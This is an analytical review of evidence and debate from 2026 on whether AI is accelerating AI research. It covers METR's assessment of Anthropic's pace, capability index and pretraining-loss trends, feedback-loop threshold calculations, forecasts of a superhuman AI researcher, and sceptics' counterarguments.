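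The public index shows a similar pattern. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The growth rates below use this score and Epoch AI's earlier ones, and cover the periods before and after Claude Sonnet 4.5's release on September 29, 2025.

| Best public score | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to November 2026 | Acceleration factor |
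|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.5 points a year | 24.8 points a year | 2.0 |
| All developers | 14.8 points a year | 21.6 points a year | 1.5 |

These figures use only the first and last score in each period, so they are cruder than METR's. They also depend on the dates chosen. If the comparison for all developers starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and is split at GPT-5 in August 2025, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer than any acceleration across the industry.

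### A late change of method or a feedback loop

The difference between Anthropic and the industry suggests an explanation without a feedback loop. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI accounted for the industry's speed-up in 2024. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then, but began improving about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused OpenAI's speed-up, it could also have caused Anthropic's a year later.

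Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation holds only if the company began using the method on a large scale some months later. That is quite possible, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic does not publish how it divides its training. A late change of method should bring a new, steady pace, whereas the other explanation, a strengthening feedback loop, predicts that progress will keep getting faster.

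A jump in scores could also look like a steeper slope, because a line drawn through it is steeper even if the rate of progress before and after is unchanged. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus, scored much higher than the models before it. dprkay (2026) replotted the AECI data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. METR had already argued against the explanation that there was a jump but no change in slope.

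Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But the public knows little about these models beyond their scores, and some may be early and late versions of the same model.

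### How much of the change is due to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Tadepalli objects that AI's share would fall below half if the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from training, were counted separately.

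One way to test the estimate is to ask how much faster researchers would have to work. Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling their speed, because training runs and experiments also depend on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times faster, or perhaps ten times faster once ideas have become harder to find.

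The table uses Greenblatt's rule from the discussion of experiments to repeat the calculation for each of METR's figures. The calculation assumes that AI produces 80% of the extra progress and that algorithms normally supply two-thirds of all progress.

| Acceleration factor | Factor due to AI alone | Research speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5× | 2.0× |
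| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1× | 3.8× |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2× | 8.1× |

In July, Kwa's central estimate was that Anthropic's researchers got about 2.5 times as much done with coding agents, which is enough for an acceleration factor of 1.4 but not 1.9. A labour speed-up of 3.8 is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March. By October, some answers in informal polls on the company's Slack were as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these little weight because respondents had not thought much about them. The estimates can be reconciled if uplift rose considerably between July and October, or if the true acceleration was nearer 1.4.

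METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently, so if AI caused the acceleration, it did so mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. The speed-up could still be large, because people can work much faster with tools that need direction.

The price of computing power is another indirect sign. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted in the spring of 2026 that computing power might be getting more expensive. That would happen if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip would do more valuable work and companies would pay more for it. But growing customer demand would also raise prices. Todd thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

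### What the redactions leave out

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This judgement covers shortages METR could look for inside one company, and it does not establish that the pace will rise. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers can't tell how METR weighed the limits on review, experiments and chips that have held back gains at earlier steps.

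The redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and they also affect the main conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to say which ones depended on redacted material.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so it may not make the case much stronger. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend more closely than the other evidence, but the trend alone can't identify a cause. The 80% attribution depends much more on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders have not seen.

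### Anthropic's factor of 2

Anthropic had described its own pace in a risk report three months earlier. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position in August was that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

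The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version of the policy, the company meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

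Anthropic's public statement compares research with AI to research without it at the same moment. METR's later estimate, a factor of 1.9, compares one period with an earlier one, so it also includes the effects of every other change at the company. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7, which agrees with the public statement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. At about the same time, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

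METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which argued that automated research posed very little risk. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, the situation METR and Anthropic were discussing by autumn.

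### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure that does not depend on benchmark questions. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same text from its codebase, which it had kept out of training. The figures are log-perplexities, which fall as a base model gives more probability to the text that comes next.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the usual choice, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February and about 14% a year afterwards. The change is striking because loss normally becomes harder to reduce as it gets lower.

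OpenAI's research did not necessarily become seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Once the company solved the problem, it could apply all the delayed improvements together and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. Progress measured from released models would then appear to accelerate suddenly, even if researchers had worked at a constant pace.

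A two-year backlog can account for most of the sevenfold change in how fast loss falls, but not necessarily all of it. Nine months at the new rate would lower loss by about 0.117. Adding the two slow years before that gives a total fall of about 0.161 over 2.75 years, or 0.059 a year, which is still 2.7 times the earlier rate. More computing power could account for the remaining difference.

The choice of test text could also matter. If newer models trained on a larger share of code, they would predict OpenAI's codebase better without improving as much on other text. Tests on several kinds of text would show whether the break is general.

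Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores therefore began improving faster in 2024, while loss did not.

In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models broke sharply from its trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers a benchmark question. A model could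 therefore become much better at predicting tokens without an equal gain in answering benchmark questions.

Benchmarks may also be too easy to measure the full improvement, because a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

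### The public record of discoveries

Loss and benchmarks measure what models can do under test conditions. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush looked instead at what people and AI together had found. They collected public records from software security, mathematics and algorithms up to August 2026 and checked whether discoveries had become more frequent since January.

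Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The last column below extends each 2026 count to a full year at the same pace.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× |

AI received credit for almost half of the new reports in cURL and OpenSSL, but for only 11% in Firefox and about 1% at Microsoft. Some of the rise may be due to money spent looking for flaws. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Many of the new discoveries are also minor. In cURL, 22 of the 36 had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, reported flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous half-year, while flaws that attackers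 are known to have used rose by 10%. However, attacks can come months or years after a report.

Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but the evidence was harder to interpret. The number of new combinatorics papers nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though this count is a poor measure of their value. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which Cunningham and Rush considered only weak evidence of acceleration.

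Algorithms matter most for the feedback loop, and Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware. Successive versions of Gurobi, a program for solving optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster. Another of the seven records, the best exponent for matrix multiplication, fell by only 0.004 between 1990 and 2024, but after their study, in October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it by 0.12, to 9/4. The exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, so the discovery won't necessarily make training runs faster.

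The record closest to AI development is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Five of the improvements came from AI, and they contributed fairly little to the total. Progress became more regular after September 2025, but Cunningham and Rush could not tell whether this was a real acceleration or whether AI helped more than the entries acknowledge.

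This figure helps show what METR's result would require. If algorithmic efficiency at Anthropic had also been growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling overall progress would require it to grow 2.5 times as fast, or about tenfold a year. The public records show no clear change of that size. But gains on a small model may differ from gains on a large one, and competitors in a speedrun have far less computing power than a leading company.

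AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, since they have announced only a few examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI says that a process launched and monitored by GPT-5.6 Sol made its models over 15% more efficient at generating text. Outsiders may also have weaker tools for this kind of work, because Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models.

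## Whether current gains are large enough to sustain acceleration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop in AI research was still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They calculated that the loop would reach that threshold if one more point on the ECI raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was about 9% per point, and they think it is rising.

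### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

The calculation follows one extra ECI point around the loop. A better model raises research effort, which combines the work of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI agents. More effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms raise the next model's score. The loop sustains itself if one point leads to more than one further point:

**extra research effort per point × return to research × points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1**

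The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. It is lower when new ideas are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both grown about threefold a year. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. For effort, they rely on estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and experiment compute about threefold. They leave out the compute used to run agents because companies don't publish what they spend on it.

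The last factor, 6.5, comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. If one ECI point raises research effort by some fraction, it then leads to 6.5 times that fraction in further points. The loop breaks even when the fraction is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive for the loop to break even.

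The figure of 9% per point comes from Anthropic's staff survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and growth of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of about four.

### How sensitive the result is

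The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate range widely. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth in efficiency varies.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
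| 3× | Pretraining, the value used | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | All of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | All of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But that estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, dates from 2026, when research effort may also have been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be 1 again and the threshold would go back to 15%.

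The 9% is more likely too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's work, which is only one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, a fourfold labour speed-up increases research effort 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. Redwood Research guessed in April that the true labour speed-up was only about 1.55-fold, which would mean about 1.5% per point under the same rule. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which is a tier above Opus. If Mythos Preview was 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than 16, the fourfold gain would be 7% per point.

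Later reports from staff don't clearly show the gain per point rising. In October, Anthropic employees informally estimated their uplift at about 12-fold, three times the March figure. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's best public score rose about 11.5 points, from Claude Fable 5, which is in the same class as Mythos Preview, to Fable 5.2. Reported uplift therefore grew about 10% per point, before adjusting for any exaggeration.

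Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more compute for running agents. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to agents gives the gain in total research effort. If that share were 10%, for illustration, the gain would be 1.5% to 3% per point. Agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending for the gain per point to reach the 15% threshold.

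Another weakness is the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Some methods help only large models, so a company with a fixed number of chips may gain little from them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithmic progress stops raising capability once it gets ahead of the available training compute, which would stop the loop however productive the researchers were.

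### A loop below the threshold can still double the pace

At 9% per point, each ECI point leads to 0.56 of a further point, which leads to 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. If staff and experiment compute keep growing at a steady rate while training compute stays fixed, algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, or 1.4 times as fast at 5% per point. In both cases, progress speeds up and then settles at a new steady rate.

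METR's central figures suggest that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which requires research to go about 2.1 times as fast. A loop below the threshold, at 9% per point, could produce that speed-up, and so could one above the threshold. The size of the current speed-up therefore can't show whether it will continue.

Because companies are still adding staff and chips, a feedback loop below the threshold for sustained acceleration can look much like one above it for some time. The difference would become clear if companies stopped adding either.

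### Cotra's calculation

In November, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from METR's estimate that capabilities were improving twice as fast and asking how much AI must be helping researchers. The calculation has three steps:

1. If AI doubles overall progress without extra compute, algorithms must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Experiments need compute as well as labour, so the labour speed-up must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
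3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times.

Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The first step is fairly safe. Greenblatt's estimate that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress implies a factor of 2.5, and a share of one half would imply 3. Cotra uses a range starting at 2 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

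Squaring assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 on labour. Other plausible exponents give very different answers.

| Exponent on labour | Labour speed-up for 2× faster algorithms | Labour speed-up for 3× faster algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 7.4× |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4× | 9× |
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |

The argument infers how useful AI is from an observed speed-up, so assuming a tighter compute limit makes AI look more useful. If the exponent is 0.3, either researchers work at least 10 times as fast or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

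The third step may matter more than Cotra's modest adjustment suggests. Suppose staff and experiment compute each triple every year, and that this used to keep algorithmic progress steady. Keeping progress at twice the old rate then requires research effort to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Staff and compute provide a factor of three, so AI has to provide another factor of three. With an exponent of 0.5, the labour speed-up must therefore grow ninefold a year. To keep the pace from falling, it would have to rise from 4 to 10 in five months and to 36 after a year.

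The uplift that Anthropic's staff report has grown more slowly than that. It rose from 4-fold in March to 12-fold in October, an annual rate of 6.6-fold. If both figures were accurate, algorithmic progress would stay well above its old rate for some time but would not stay at double that rate. The two polls were informal and may not be comparable, so this calculation illustrates how demanding the condition is and is not a forecast.

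### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The result depends on how quickly the pace increases. The next table uses Anthropic's public ECI growth before October 2025, 12.5 points a year, as its unit and starts from double that rate.

| What happens to the pace over the next year | Years of progress at the earlier rate | ECI points gained |
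|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2× | 2.0 | 25 |
| Doubles once | 2.9 | 36 |
| Doubles every six months | 4.3 | 54 |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 | 135 |

The best public score on the ECI rose by about 47 points between April 2024 and November 2026. If the pace doubled every six months, Anthropic would make more progress than that in one year. However, no ECI score marks superintelligence, and a year of measurements is too short to tell these rows apart. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point more generally in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date of an event dramatically.

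The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. By its definition, AI becomes a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several methods to estimate when this would happen.

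| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of progress in research judgement continues | July to September 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of automated tasks at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

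The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work. The first method does not require compounding, since it continues the recent trend without further acceleration. It depends on how much research judgement a model needs to replace people.

Less than three months before these forecasts, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. METR's estimate could mean that the old model was badly wrong, or the estimate could be too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly favor the first explanation. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, but they warn that they wrote their analysis quickly and it may contain errors.

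Other forecasters are less sure. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI Futures author, puts the chance above 50%. In August 2025, well before METR's report, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines algorithmic efficiency and training compute, would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, was 8%.

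### Easy improvements and one-time jumps

Sceptics accept that AI is speeding up research and doubt that the gains will keep building on one another. A simple model explains how both can be true. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them slowly. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches:

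**share left = h × e^−(human effort + agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^−(human effort)**

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and each kind of effort is weighted by how quickly it finds apples. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it affects the apples higher up.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, agents can find only the 40 easiest, and people have already found half of the improvements at every level of difficulty. Agents can quickly find the 20 that remain among the easiest 40. The other 30 remaining improvements are too hard for them, and running ten times as many agents doesn't help. If the next model can find the 50 easiest instead of 40, it will add only five more. Between these increases in agents' abilities, people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements each year as before.

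This economic model predicts a jump in progress with each new AI model, followed by a return to the old rate, whereas most economic models of AI research predict a lasting increase in the rate. If AI models arrive often enough, the jumps can look like smooth, faster growth, so a year of rapid progress at Anthropic would be consistent with either prediction.

Evidence available in spring 2026 suggested that agents mostly found easy improvements. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the code that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and around 20 of them together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a new human-developed optimiser cut training time by 21%, while two AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. On a separate benchmark, an agent made one program 142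 times as fast, but did so by replacing slow Python code with a standard fast library.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent at the time could improve an already well-tuned algorithm as much as a skilled person would in a week to a month. A second run would not produce the same gain again, because the first would already have found most of the improvements the agent could find.

### Friction and the cost of keeping pace

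In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives a different reason to expect the gains to shrink. He argues that agents are good at improving one number at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A change that lowers a model's loss may not make it more useful. In post-training, Lambert puts over 90% of the difficulty in the last 1% to 3% of performance, where a gain on one kind of task can easily worsen performance on another. Adding more agents also produces more repetition. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who used it to describe how further progress gets harder as scientists learn more about intelligence.

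By October, Lambert expected much faster engineering but had not changed this view. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years. Experiments would become far easier, and good ideas would become more valuable relative to good execution. Lambert doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

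The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, but it is not an extreme reading of the data. It matches a gain of 1.5% to 3% per ECI point, which is the estimate based on agents' share of research spending if that share is 10%.

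Naam argues more broadly that progress has been steady only because companies have put exponentially more resources into it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, some of the help from better AI goes towards keeping the old pace. The ninefold yearly growth in uplift calculated above shows how much help that could take. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do.

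Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's November report weakened that claim. The argument about the loop's strength doesn't depend on that claim, because a loop far below the threshold can still speed up progress. Naam calls for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Replies to the sceptics

Easy improvements may be enough to sustain acceleration. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research rewards the work current models do well: trying many well-defined ideas and connecting results from neighbouring fields. Mathematicians value new concepts for their own sake, but AI companies mainly care whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already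 knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the design two years earlier by combining known ideas.

The agents have also quickly become able to solve harder problems. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was solving the easiest of many open problems. By November, Patel reports, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Tao's description fit the models of that spring but was a poor guide to what their successors could do later that year.

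Mathematics may still be an imperfect guide to AI research. A computer can check a proof without training a model, but testing a new pretraining method may take weeks on thousands of chips. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to make the smallest gains in pretraining and the largest in fast work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for that kind of work than for pretraining.

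Research judgement, the ability sceptics most often say AI lacks, also seems to be improving. Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, though they rarely improved on a researcher's strong choices. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but leading a task set by a person is different from deciding which tasks are worth doing. This evidence counts against a fixed limit on what agents can do but doesn't show how far they are from replacing the best researchers.

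The apple-picking model itself allows self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's reach by METR's time horizon. If each doubling of that horizon leads to improvements that more than double the next generation's, acceleration sustains itself without people. This requires many undiscovered improvements just above the agents' present reach. Nobody knows whether they exist, although Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no diminishing returns at Anthropic strong enough to prevent further acceleration.

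A final reply is that companies don't have to meet the 15% threshold, because their computing power is still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. As long as that growth continues, even a weak feedback loop adds to progress that is already fast. Todd estimated in the spring that existing trends could lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years without any acceleration, and in one to two years with it.

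Growth at that rate can't continue indefinitely. Power, capital and the size of the economy all limit how many chips companies can buy, and public opposition has also become a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If growth in computing power slowed before the loop reached the threshold, progress would slow too.

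### What the two sides disagree about

AI companies could largely settle some of these disagreements. They know how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how much they spend on running agents, and how many recent improvements came from AI. If they published these figures, outsiders could replace the weakest numbers in the calibration. The companies could also record whether agents keep finding improvements in the same code or soon run out, which would test the apple-picking model directly.

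Other disagreements are about which model is right, and more current data would do less to settle them. Cotra's Cobb-Douglas formula and a formula in which compute is harder to replace give similar results for today's modest speed-ups but very different results for much larger ones. Forecasts for 2027 also depend on whether the gain per ECI point keeps rising, as Lifland and colleagues assume in one of their methods, or falls as easy improvements run out.

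Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that could help choose between the models. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their results. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would achieve almost nothing, but doubling both would double progress, compute is the bottleneck.

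The rest of the dispute is about what "compounding" means. Naam asks whether AI progress could sustain itself at a company that had stopped adding staff and chips. Cotra, like Lifland and colleagues, is trying to predict what will happen at companies that keep buying chips. Lambert expects a "massive acceleration" in engineering but rejects recursive self-improvement, a term Ord would apply even if people did almost all the work. If AI doubled the pace of progress for three years and the pace then levelled off, Naam could correctly say that the loop had never sustained itself, and Cotra could also correctly say that AI had dramatically accelerated research.
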